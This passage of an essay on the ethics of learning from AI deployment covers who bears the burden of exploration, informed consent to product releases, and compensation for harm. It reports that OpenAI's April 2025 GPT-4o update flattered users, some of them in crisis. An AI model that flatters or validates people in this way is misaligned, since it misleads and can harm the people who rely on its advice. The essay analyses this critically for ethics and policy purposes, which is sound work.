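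The result shows that a very unequal division of harm can be corrected with little increase in total harm, and that an organizer who looks only at the total would never notice the inequality. No patient received a dose from this algorithm, so the result does not show that any real trial treated a racial group this way.

### Free riding

In Baek and Farias's model, someone decides who explores. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020), people decide for themselves after watching one another, like diners who choose restaurants from other people's ratings. A diner who relies only on personal experience has to keep testing alternatives, and their regret grows with the logarithm of the number of meals. The regret of a free rider who watches such a diner stays below a fixed limit. The free rider may not even need to know whether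 the other diner enjoyed the meals, because seeing which restaurants that diner returns to is enough if that diner chooses well overall.

Later users of an AI product are free riders in this sense, though they may have done nothing wrong. Parents who wait a year before letting a child use a chatbot are being prudent, but they benefit from other families' discovery of its faults, and nobody would find those faults if every family waited.

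Free riding works less well for people who are unlike the explorers. When diners have different tastes, Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the free rider's tastes are roughly a blend of the other diners' and the free rider knows both those diners' tastes and how their meals went. A vegetarian, for example, learns little from people who order steak. Similarly, a safety fix that a company developed on conversations with English-speaking adults may do little for a teenager who writes in another language, so the teenager can face the same risks as an early user despite arriving late.

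### Early users and heavy users

The logarithm in these formulas means that most exploration happens early. Because the logarithm of 100 million is twice the logarithm of 10,000, about half of the trials made on the first 100 million people fall on the first 10,000. The formulas are only long-run approximations, but chatbots show a similar general pattern. ChatGPT had no parental controls until September 2025, so teenagers who used it before then lacked a protection that was available to later users.

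AI companies often depart from the model in a way that increases harm. Once a few thousand people have tried a doubtful option, trying it on millions more adds much more harm but little knowledge. OpenAI nevertheless released its sycophantic ChatGPT update to all users within about a day. A staged release is closer to the model, but it makes the early group smaller and easier to identify, which raises the question of who should be in it.

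Among people who start using a product on the same day, those who use it most are exposed most. Suppose a fault appears at random in one conversation in 10,000. Someone who has two conversations a week has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it within a year, while someone who has 20 a day has about a 52 percent chance. This isn't obviously unfair, because heavy users usually benefit most from the product.

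An uneven distribution of harm is harder to defend when heavy use is part of the problem. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that safety tests usually judge a chatbot's replies one at a time, so they can miss emotional dependence that builds up over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule. The person who talks to the chatbot every night then bears a harm that a light user will never face. This harm is also hard to count because incident databases mostly record single events.

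### Children, people in crisis and other vulnerable groups

The databases give a rough idea of who gets hurt. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports harm to members of the public going about ordinary civic life in 39 percent of 962 incidents, to users in 35 percent and to vulnerable people in 34 percent, with some incidents in more than one category. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and finds that most of them harmed people who were not using the system. It concludes that those who choose the technology's benefits run relatively little risk, and that most of the harm falls on people who made no such choice.

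The incident databases are good evidence that harm to non-users is common, but weaker evidence that it outweighs harm to users. News outlets favor stories about deepfakes, which nearly always hurt someone other than the user, and rarely report that a chatbot gave somebody poor advice. The databases also don't show how many people in each group were exposed, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm for any group.

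Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The most common harms to individual children were to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, 316 of which involved sexualized depictions. Psychological harm came next with 409, including 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers attributed 196 incidents mainly to a technical failure of the model and 779 to how the product was designed, deployed or governed, though their coders agreed only moderately when classifying causes.

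Children are often the least able to do anything about a fault in an AI system. Jiao and colleagues note that the harmed child is frequently not the person who accepted the terms, set up the system or could seek a remedy. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to make nude images from ordinary photographs of female classmates who had never used the app themselves.

People in crisis are so few that an update can harm them badly and still look like a success. Suppose that 15 users in 10,000 are in crisis, in line with OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent, and that an update harms each of them by 100 points but benefits everyone else by 1 point. The total across all 10,000 users still rises by 8,485 points.

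Speakers of poorly tested languages are the hardest of these groups to assess. Richards and colleagues' incidents come almost entirely from English-language media reports, so a fault that harms people only in Amharic or Khmer could continue for years without appearing in any of these counts. The company may not know about the fault either, in which case these users bear the harm of exploration without anyone learning from it.

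Vulnerabilities can also combine. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) analyzed 5,300 incident reports and found harms up to three times greater for people with particular combinations of traits, such as adolescent girls and lower-class people of color. Harm was also amplified for upper-class political elites, perhaps because they are attractive targets for deepfakes. Powerful people can therefore be likely targets too, although a politician has far better means of responding than an adolescent girl does.

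### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and suggests possible matches. When officers rely on a wrong match, they can arrest the wrong person, even one who has never heard of the software. Police departments often introduce new surveillance tools in low-income neighborhoods of color, so residents are subjected to the technology early, whether or not they want to be.

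Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States are small and inconsistent:

- The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, knew of at least seven in 2024, nearly all of them of Black people.
- The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) gives at least eight, and adds that the full number is unknown because police have few duties to disclose.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.
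- The ACLU of Georgia's *more than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman who lost her job because of her arrest and was still recovering five years later, and refers to at least thirteen other people.
- Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the man in its headline as the fifteenth.

These figures are better evidence of who is harmed than of whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common, since organizations count different cases and some cases emerge years later. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though the Florida man is white, and Biometric Update notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between racial groups in US government tests.

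Equal accuracy across races would not make the burden equal. Suppose that one search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest whatever the suspect's race, and that police run 8,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for white ones. They would wrongly arrest eight Black people and two white people. To even out the burden, police would have to change whom they search for, or stop treating a match as sufficient reason for an arrest.

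Much of the fault also lies with people. The Federation of American Scientists describes these errors as "as much human as machine". The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, studied a related technology, cameras that identify cars, and attributed only about a third of the mistakes it found to the machine. In San Diego, a system matched a red Alfa Romeo to an attempted carjacking. The car had been five miles away at the time, but officers arrested all three people in it. In the Baltimore area, a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues point out that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

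The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) describes three cases in which the city's police wrongly arrested people after facial recognition errors. After lawsuits and a settlement in 2024, the department adopted stricter rules, and its searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023. The errors harmed the people arrested, but other Detroit residents are presumably safer because of the changes that followed. That benefit did not extend to a grandmother in Tennessee who spent months in jail after a false match, a case described in the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026).

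### Where the model fails

The bandit model measures every loss in the same unit. But Li and colleagues needed 41 kinds of harm in 12 categories to describe their incidents, and there is no obvious way to weigh a wrongful arrest against a wrong answer about taxes. Anyone who wants to minimize the total loss has to choose those weights. The Nash solution avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require comparing one group's units with another's. Measuring A's gains in dollars instead of cents divides every product by 100, so the division with the largest product stays the same. But the decision-maker still needs one scale for all the harms within a group, which is unrealistic even for a single group such as children.

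The model also leaves out any loss that grows more slowly than the logarithm of T. Other researchers give an example in which the presence of a majority makes a minority worse off for a time, and Baek and Farias explain that such an effect disappears in the long run. Leaving out these losses is reasonable for advertisements but not for deaths, where even a single early loss matters.

A more basic difference is that in real life, usually nobody decides who bears the harm from exploration. OpenAI did not choose which of its users would be in crisis when GPT-4o was at its most flattering. Exceptions include staged releases, age limits and a police chief's choice of neighborhood. Some companies also let software decide which users get which version of a product. The model applies almost literally to these automated experiments, and the company could program the software to distribute the harm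 more fairly. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that such experiments were already under way on a massive scale and that their risks had received too little attention.

Even where a company does choose, it has little reason to minimize everyone's losses if other people bear most of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings in which US-listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. In half of the cases, the company didn't mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The share was 41 percent when the incident harmed individuals or organizations, 53 percent when it harmed groups and 78 percent when it harmed society at large. These omissions are consistent with companies paying most attention to the losses they bear themselves, but they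 don't prove that companies ignored the harm, because companies write these filings for investors.

Bystanders don't fit Baek and Farias's model, which judges a division by comparing each group's loss with what it would have lost by learning alone, because bystanders had nothing to learn. Alone they would have lost nothing, so any harm that brings them no benefit leaves them worse off than they would be without cooperation. By Baek and Farias's definition, that makes the arrangement unfair, however much everyone else gains. Pedestrians near a driverless car that is much safer than human drivers do get a benefit in return, but the women whose photographs Grok edited got none.

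### Does everyone take a turn?

A defender of learning from deployment can reply that everyone is an early user of something. One person runs into the faults in a new chatbot, another runs into those in a new car, and each benefits from what the other went through. On this view, the burdens should roughly even out over a lifetime.

This argument is a good one when harms are small and frequent. Suppose a person uses 100 new products, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wasting an afternoon. About 97 people in 100 will lose between 4 and 16 afternoons, so the losses are spread fairly evenly. People also choose many products for themselves, and those who buy early are often those who can best cope with a disappointment.

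Rare and severe harms do not even out across people. If each person uses 1,000 products, and each product has a one-in-100,000 chance of ruining their life, about 99 people in 100 will never be harmed and one will be ruined. Everyone may have faced the same risk beforehand, but using more products does not even out the harm within a lifetime, because someone who has died cannot benefit from what is learned when others are harmed.

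Recorded incidents suggest that the risks of AI deployment do not fall at random. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* found that among incidents whose harms fell unevenly, 30 percent did so by race and 19 percent by sex. *AI for All* (2024) linked 189 of 551 incidents to diversity and inclusion, with race again the most common factor and gender second. Both drew on the AI Incident Database, so they partly count the same events, and neither measured how often each group encountered an AI system. Still, the wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition follow a similar pattern, which is to be expected if police are likely to try new tools in the same neighborhoods where they tried earlier ones.

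A proper test would follow the same people across many products and add up what they lost and gained. Incident databases record events, so they cannot do this. The grandmother in Tennessee has probably benefited from faults that other people found in her phone or her car, but those benefits are very unlikely to make up for months in jail.

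## Consent and the idea of release as an experiment

People accept a burden more readily if they agreed to bear it. A volunteer in a drug trial may get the worse treatment, but the researchers warned her of that beforehand and she could have said no. Nobody asked for consent from the people who used GPT-4o after an update made it flattering, or from the women whose photographs Grok edited. How much the lack of consent matters depends partly on whether a company that releases an AI product is experimenting on people.

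### Whether a release is an experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger thought that new technology in general was a social experiment. Their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (first edition 1983) argues that engineers need the informed consent of the people who will live with what they build. In 1994, Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote about "real-world experiments" for similar reasons, focusing on how hard it is to predict the risks of a new technology.

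The idea of release as an experiment needs a limit, or every new bridge would count as one. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers had run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years when van de Poel wrote, but that is very little experience for judging a waste store that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

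Chatbots are in a similar position. Since ChatGPT became public in November 2022, people have learned that it makes up facts, but not enough time has passed for anyone to know what happens to people who confide in a chatbot from childhood. Each new model also makes some of what people learned from earlier ones out of date.

A reasonable objection to calling a product release an experiment is that selling differs from research. Researchers recruit people to learn something general and may give them a treatment that doesn't help them, whereas a company gives people something they want and learns a few things in the process. If learning from customers were enough to make a release an experiment, a restaurant serving a new dish would be experimenting on its diners.

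The objection is right about the restaurant but less convincing for a company that gives learning as one of its reasons for releasing the product, as OpenAI has done since 2022. If such a company excuses a harm by pointing to what the industry learned from it, the company is relying on the purpose that defines research, and it's hard to see why it should escape all of researchers' duties.

Many experiments are good, so calling a release an experiment doesn't condemn it. Van de Poel argues that a release carries the risks of an experiment whether or not anyone planned it as one. It often lacks what makes an experiment worth running, such as a question chosen in advance, a comparison group and a rule for when to stop. He quotes a European expert group that worried in 2007 about citizens becoming subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

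In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor applies this complaint to AI and calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. Taylor traces the practice to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which a company never quite finishes a product and watches people use it. "Extreme" seems fair for the scale, but in many of Taylor's examples, such as students who cheat and lawyers who file invented citations, the user was also partly responsible.

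### Why universities need ethics review and companies usually don't

Modern research ethics grew out of abuses, above all the Nazi medical experiments and the US Public Health Service's four-decade syphilis study at Tuskegee. The main US regulation is now the Common Rule, which covers research on people that the federal government funds or carries out. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Before a study starts, an institutional review board, usually a committee at the university, has to approve it. The board checks that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the risks are reasonable given the benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that people will give informed consent. It also looks at monitoring, privacy and extra protection for vulnerable people.

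A company that tests its own product usually falls outside the rule for two reasons. It funds the testing itself, and it aims to improve the product rather than produce general knowledge. Makers of drugs and medical devices are subject to separate rules, but makers of general-purpose chatbots mostly aren't.

The best-known example is a 2014 study by Adam Kramer of Facebook with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, both at Cornell University when it took place. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and very slightly more negative ones. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread through a social network.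 They also wrote that users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research".

Cornell's review board had decided that the project did not come under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. According to Retraction Watch, the paper's editor said the data had presumably already existed when the Cornell researchers applied. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. After an outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, but that "as a private company Facebook was under no obligation to conform". He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed those principles.

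Researchers still rely on the same division of labor. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination advertisements in six countries. The researchers did not seek consent because Meta, Facebook's parent company, handled all the data about individuals and passed on only totals. A university board approved the study on that basis. The decision was probably sensible, since an advertisement for a vaccine is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same reason for not seeking consent would apply to a riskier experiment if Meta held the data.

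Hospitals offer a closer comparison with an AI company's updates. A hospital that tries a small change to its usual care may be doing "quality improvement" rather than research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, and such projects often need neither review nor consent. An AI company could say the same about adjusting a chatbot. However, hospital patients also have doctors who owe them a duty of care and can lose their licenses. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a crisis has no equivalent protection, so the lack of outside review matters more.

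### What valid consent needs

*Laying the groundwork*, a paper about involving the public in medical research for children, uses the Facebook study to teach three elements of informed consent: people must receive the relevant facts (information), understand them (comprehension) and decide without pressure (voluntariness). The Nuremberg Code and the Helsinki Declaration, two of the founding documents of research ethics, add the right to withdraw once the study has begun. How well these four requirements are met varies greatly from person to person.

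An adult who accepts the terms comes closest to meeting the conditions for consent. Some companies now give fairly frank warnings. Google tells users in the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that the assistant can make purchases or share their data with others unexpectedly, and asks them to supervise it closely when it browses the web. Someone who reads this and still lets Gemini book a holiday has accepted a known risk. Such warnings were harder to find when ChatGPT came out. Raicu points out in *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure* that OpenAI's announcement mentioned plausible but wrong answers only after the sample conversations, the methods and several buttons inviting people to try it.

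Understanding is the weaker part of users' consent. Few people read the terms, and a warning about mistakes doesn't prepare anyone for a chatbot that wrongly agrees with them, because agreement doesn't feel like a mistake. An adult who used ChatGPT in April 2025 had arguably consented to wrong answers, but not to a version that had just become much more flattering.

Most adults are free to refuse to use a chatbot, though less so if their employer has built it into their work. Taylor gives the harsher example of trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where someone who refuses may not have another way to get help. Adults can also stop using a chatbot by closing their account, but if it is online, they usually can't decline an update and keep the version they agreed to.

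A teenager can't give this consent alone. Research on children normally requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. A chatbot company often has neither in any meaningful form. A parent may not know that the teenager has an account, and even a parent who has set up ChatGPT's parental controls hasn't agreed to risks that the company has explained.

A user in a mental health crisis may have been able to consent when they signed up. Many people with a mental illness can make their own decisions, so a diagnosis doesn't prove that someone can't. But the ability to decide can come and go. A doctor can check it at the bedside, whereas a company has only the user's click at sign-up, which might be two years old. Withdrawing also becomes harder if the person has come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI's trusted contact feature partly addresses the problem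 because people can set it up while they are well, but agreeing to be rescued doesn't show that they agreed to the danger.

For **a bystander**, none of the four requirements is met, since no one has asked them anything. Raicu thinks OpenAI failed to consider students and teachers before releasing ChatGPT, and her account of what followed shows how even a fix can harm bystanders. In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool for spotting AI-written text. On a difficult set of English texts, it correctly flagged 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. At those rates, in a class of 100 where 20 students hand in ChatGPT's work, the tool would flag about five of the 20 and about seven of the 80 who did their own writing. A student who had never opened ChatGPT could therefore be accused of using it, and had no way to opt out.

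### Permission to use conversations

AI companies do ask for one kind of permission, which is to train their models on what people type. The terms of three leading chatbots are broadly similar for personal accounts:

- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* tells users that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that they can switch it off for new conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a parent may manage this setting for a linked teenager. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.
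- **Claude:** Anthropic used to train on conversations only if users turned the setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that from September 2025 it could do so unless they turned it off. In Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company said it would keep data for five years if users allowed training and 30 days if they didn't. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains, including to train its safety team's models.
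- **Gemini:** An automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) found that Google saves conversations and uses them for improvement by default. With the "Keep activity" setting off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback, in which case it also collects the last 24 hours of chats. Human reviewers may still read chats to protect users and the public. If a reviewer has read a chat to improve the service, Google can keep it for up to three years even if the user deletes it.

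Not opting out is weak evidence of consent, because a user who never opened the settings looks the same as one who agreed. Where feedback is exempt from the opt-out, a user who reports a harmful answer may also give up more privacy than one who stays silent, even though the company most needs to hear from users who report harm.

Even a well-designed data permission doesn't cover consent to a risk of harm. In April 2025, users who had switched off training got the flattering version of GPT-4o like everyone else, and users who leave training on don't get worse advice as a result. The setting affects what a company may learn from a conversation, but it has almost no effect on what the conversation may do to the user. When OpenAI replayed old conversations to test new models, it needed only permission to use the data, because nobody received the new answers. A live release exposes people to those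 answers, and the training setting gives them no way to accept or refuse that exposure.

### Why asking everyone doesn't work

Van de Poel gives two reasons why individual consent can't settle whether to introduce a new technology. It would be very hard to find everyone the technology might affect, and if they all had to agree, any one of them could veto it, however large the benefits to everyone else. Medicine mostly avoids the second problem because a patient who refuses a drug doesn't stop other patients from taking it. But one person can't opt out of the risk of a nuclear meltdown while their neighbors accept it.

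His other reason is that the risks of a new technology may be unknown. A doctor running a trial can usually list a drug's possible effects, even if the odds are uncertain, but an engineer may not be able to do this for a new technology. In that case, the information that a rational person would want doesn't exist yet.

To get around the difficulty of finding everyone exposed to the risk, Martin and Schinzinger proposed publicizing the relevant information widely, in plain language, and letting a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel replies that they didn't make clear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member has a veto again. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members haven't consented, and the arrangement is really collective decision-making.

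The veto argument is sound for bystanders, but it does little to excuse AI companies from asking users for consent. Much of the risk from a chatbot falls on the person typing, who can refuse without stopping anyone else from using it. OpenAI could have offered the April update to volunteers first.

The argument from unknown risks is also weaker than it looks, because a company that can't warn people about undiscovered faults can still tell them how it tested the product, what it didn't test, and that it expects some surprises. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree on roughly those terms. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could usefully have told users, "We trained this version partly on your ratings, and some of our testers have doubts about it."

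### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel thinks individual consent fails, so he replaces it with sixteen conditions. He took the requirements in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule and sorted them under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. He then adapted them to technologies that have no single experimenter and no fixed list of subjects. He regards each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he warns against using the set as a checklist.

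OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good case to test them on because the company described it in unusual detail. The judgments below apply only to that release.

| | Condition | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Unmet |
| 2 | Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy | Partly met |
| 3 | Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met |
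| 4 | Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly met |
| 5 | Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Partly met |
| 6 | Flexibility, and no lock-in to the technology | Partly met |
| 7 | No damage to people's resilience | Partly met |
| 8 | A reasonable expectation of social benefits | Met |
| 9 | Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping it | Partly met |
| 10 | Subjects have information | Partly met |
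| 11 | Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Unmet |
| 12 | Subjects can influence the experiment | Partly met |
| 13 | Subjects can withdraw | Partly met |
| 14 | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit particularly | Unmet |
| 15 | A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Unmet |
| 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Partly met |

#### Avoiding harm (1 to 7)

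OpenAI did best on condition 3, because it withdrew the update within days. Its monitoring was good enough to catch the problem but not to show who had been harmed.

The release failed the first condition because OpenAI could have tested for flattery beforehand and didn't. The scaling up was barely gradual, since OpenAI went from a small trial group to every user in about two days.

Conditions 6 and 7 concern what happens when a technology becomes hard to give up. Although the software was easy to replace, some users were attached to GPT-4o and protested when it was removed that August. By resilience, van de Poel means the ability to cope with unforeseen dangers. Friends who disagree with you help you do that, and a chatbot that validates every doubt may displace them. A single week of flattery probably did little damage of this kind to most people, but the milder fault in GPT-4o lasted much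 longer.

#### Doing good (8 and 9)

Condition 8 requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. Medical codes require that the benefits justify the risks, but van de Poel dropped that comparison because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to make it. That is a fair reason, but nearly every product that people want to use would meet the weaker condition, so it does little to separate good releases from bad ones.

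Only OpenAI could release or withdraw the update, so in that respect responsibility was clear. It was less clear within the company what to do when the metrics looked good but the testers were uneasy.

#### Respecting autonomy (10 to 13)

Users had general warnings about errors, but OpenAI promised only afterwards to announce even subtle updates. Condition 12 gives an odd result, because users had a great deal of influence over this version through the ratings OpenAI partly trained it on, and that influence helped to cause the problem. Users who give a thumbs-up are rating one answer, not saying how OpenAI should train its model or whether to release it. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* recommends involving people in the ethical questions themselves, which would come much closer to what van de Poel has in mind.

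Users could withdraw by leaving ChatGPT. People around them could not, if a user acted on an impulse that the chatbot had encouraged.

Condition 11 replaces individual consent, and the April release did not come close to meeting it, since no elected body or agency answerable to one approved the update. Companies change their chatbots far too often for a parliament to consider every version. It would be more workable for a legislature to decide which kinds of change need review and leave individual cases to a standing body, as happens with medical research. Even that would delay improvements as well as mistakes, and a safety patch might have to wait in the same queue as a new feature.

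Van de Poel also sees that collective approval could let a majority sacrifice a minority. To prevent that, he relies on the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and on the three conditions about justice. Bystanders often can't use those rights, so nearly all of their protection has to come from the justice conditions.

#### Justice (14 to 16)

These were the weakest part of the April release. Teenagers got the same update as adults, before there were parental controls. Nobody seems to have asked whether the people most likely to be harmed by flattery would also be the ones to benefit. Parental controls, age prediction and tests for emotional reliance have since brought ChatGPT much closer to meeting condition 14 for its users. On the last condition, OpenAI could reverse the update but not what people had done on the model's advice, so the remaining remedy is compensation.

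The Nuremberg Code, written in the 1940s, contains no specific requirements about justice. Van de Poel suggests that its drafters focused on consent and avoiding harm because they were responding to Nazi crimes, and that concern with fairness between groups came later. ChatGPT's safeguards developed in a similar order, with rules against dangerous content in place long before OpenAI had much protection designed for the people most at risk.

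### What people object to

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people were angry about Facebook's study mainly because users had agreed to nothing beyond the ordinary terms of service and no outsider had properly reviewed the ethics. Both complaints are true. But Facebook was constantly adjusting which posts people saw, and users hadn't consented to those changes either. If it had shown everyone fewer cheerful posts without running an experiment, it would have affected far more people and learned less, and there might have been no scandal.

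Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. One group read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, and another that the director put up posters. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which saved more lives. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74.

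The researchers found similar results for genetic testing, retirement plans and several other subjects, though not for basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. In one version, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and each doctor always prescribed the same one of two approved drugs, so patients were already getting a drug more or less at random. People still liked the experiment less.

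Participants' explanations were inconsistent. In the four studies where the researchers classified the comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy did so, although the director hadn't asked anyone in that case either. About a quarter of the experiment group objected to "playing with lives" or something similar, compared with only one of the 791 people in the other groups.

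Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies being tested. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to a dessert that randomly contains one or the other, even if they have nothing against experiments. When the researchers reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios to allow for this, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and people's less favored policy scored 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the hospital and drug scenarios were flawed in other ways. For instance, the hospital director appeared to withhold one lifesaving reminder from each patient for no reason.

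Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. This design deals with the statistical problem. In four of five scenarios, people still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. The exception was the design of driverless cars. Overall, 24 percent called the experiment inappropriate without objecting to either policy, but 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best of the three choices.

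Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies, ran six altered versions, and concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had reproduced the effect and that the other six studies had changed the scenarios in several ways. Most likely, a sizable minority dislike experiments as such in some settings, and how the researcher describes the choice makes a large difference.

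Both sides of this dispute give reasons to be cautious about the complaint that a company "experimented on us". If Meyer and colleagues are right, some people who make it would have accepted the same treatment without the experiment, so their objection doesn't depend on how much risk anyone ran or whether anyone consented. If their critics are right, people are really objecting to what the company did, and would object just as strongly if it had done the same to everyone. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of OkCupid, a dating site that misled customers about how well they matched with someone, which would have been objectionable with or without a comparison group.

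Deferring to complaints about experiments can also leave people worse off. Pearson, an education company, drew criticism for showing encouraging messages in its software to students at some schools but not others. The students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems. Meyer and colleagues suggest that without the test, Pearson might well have followed its instincts and given the messages to everyone.

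The same reasoning applies to chatbots. If OpenAI had given its April update to a random 1 percent of users for a week and looked for signs of distress as well as approval, it would have exposed far fewer people to it and had a comparison group. Users in the actual release could be called guinea pigs at least as fairly as users in such a trial.

None of this excuses a company that tests something it has reason to think harmful. Meyer and colleagues studied choices between two options that people found acceptable and had no clear reason to prefer one over the other. They accept that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. People could resolve the inconsistency the researchers found either by asking less of experiments or by asking as much of ordinary product updates as they already ask of experiments.

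## Compensation for people who are harmed

Before air bags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of different weights and builds, including some that represented infants and pregnant women. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the accidents and made the injuries rarer and less severe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Later car buyers got safer air bags partly because earlier ones had injured other people.

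Companies are usually made to pay for harm because they were careless, and here the company may not have been. But if everyone involved knows that a product will injure a few people, and they go ahead because it benefits many others, the injured bear part of the burden of providing that benefit. Compensation shifts some of that burden to those who gain. This is why van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment include compensation for irreversible harm.

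### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism is the view that people should live by rules they could justify to each person affected. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so the complaints of many people can't be added together. And no one can reasonably reject a rule for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort would therefore be wrong, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

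Risk complicates this because nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Debris from an aircraft hits him in his field, and he loses his left arm. His lifetime risk of such an injury was one in a million, but ten million people are in his position, so about ten such injuries are likely. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about one in 22,000.

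Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone is harmed. At that point Jeb faces only a tiny risk, like the risk of cycling to work, whereas a ban would certainly stop passengers from flying, so they allow air travel. Ex post contractualists also decide before the first flight, but they give the injury its full weight because somebody will almost certainly suffer it, even if nobody can say who. Losing an arm is worse than losing the chance to fly, so they reject air travel unless something reduces the injured person's burden.

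Both groups have reason to favor compensation, because it improves the prospects of everyone under the flight path and leaves the person who gets hurt better off. If airlines can afford to pay, people on the ground can reasonably reject a rule that lets planes fly and gives the injured nothing. The groups disagree about what form the payment has to take.

### A dollar for an arm

If $1 million would fully make up for the loss of an arm, then $1 would make up for a one-in-a-million risk of that loss. The airlines could pay $1 to each of the ten million people at risk, or $1 million to each of the ten who get hurt. Either way, the cost is about $10 million.

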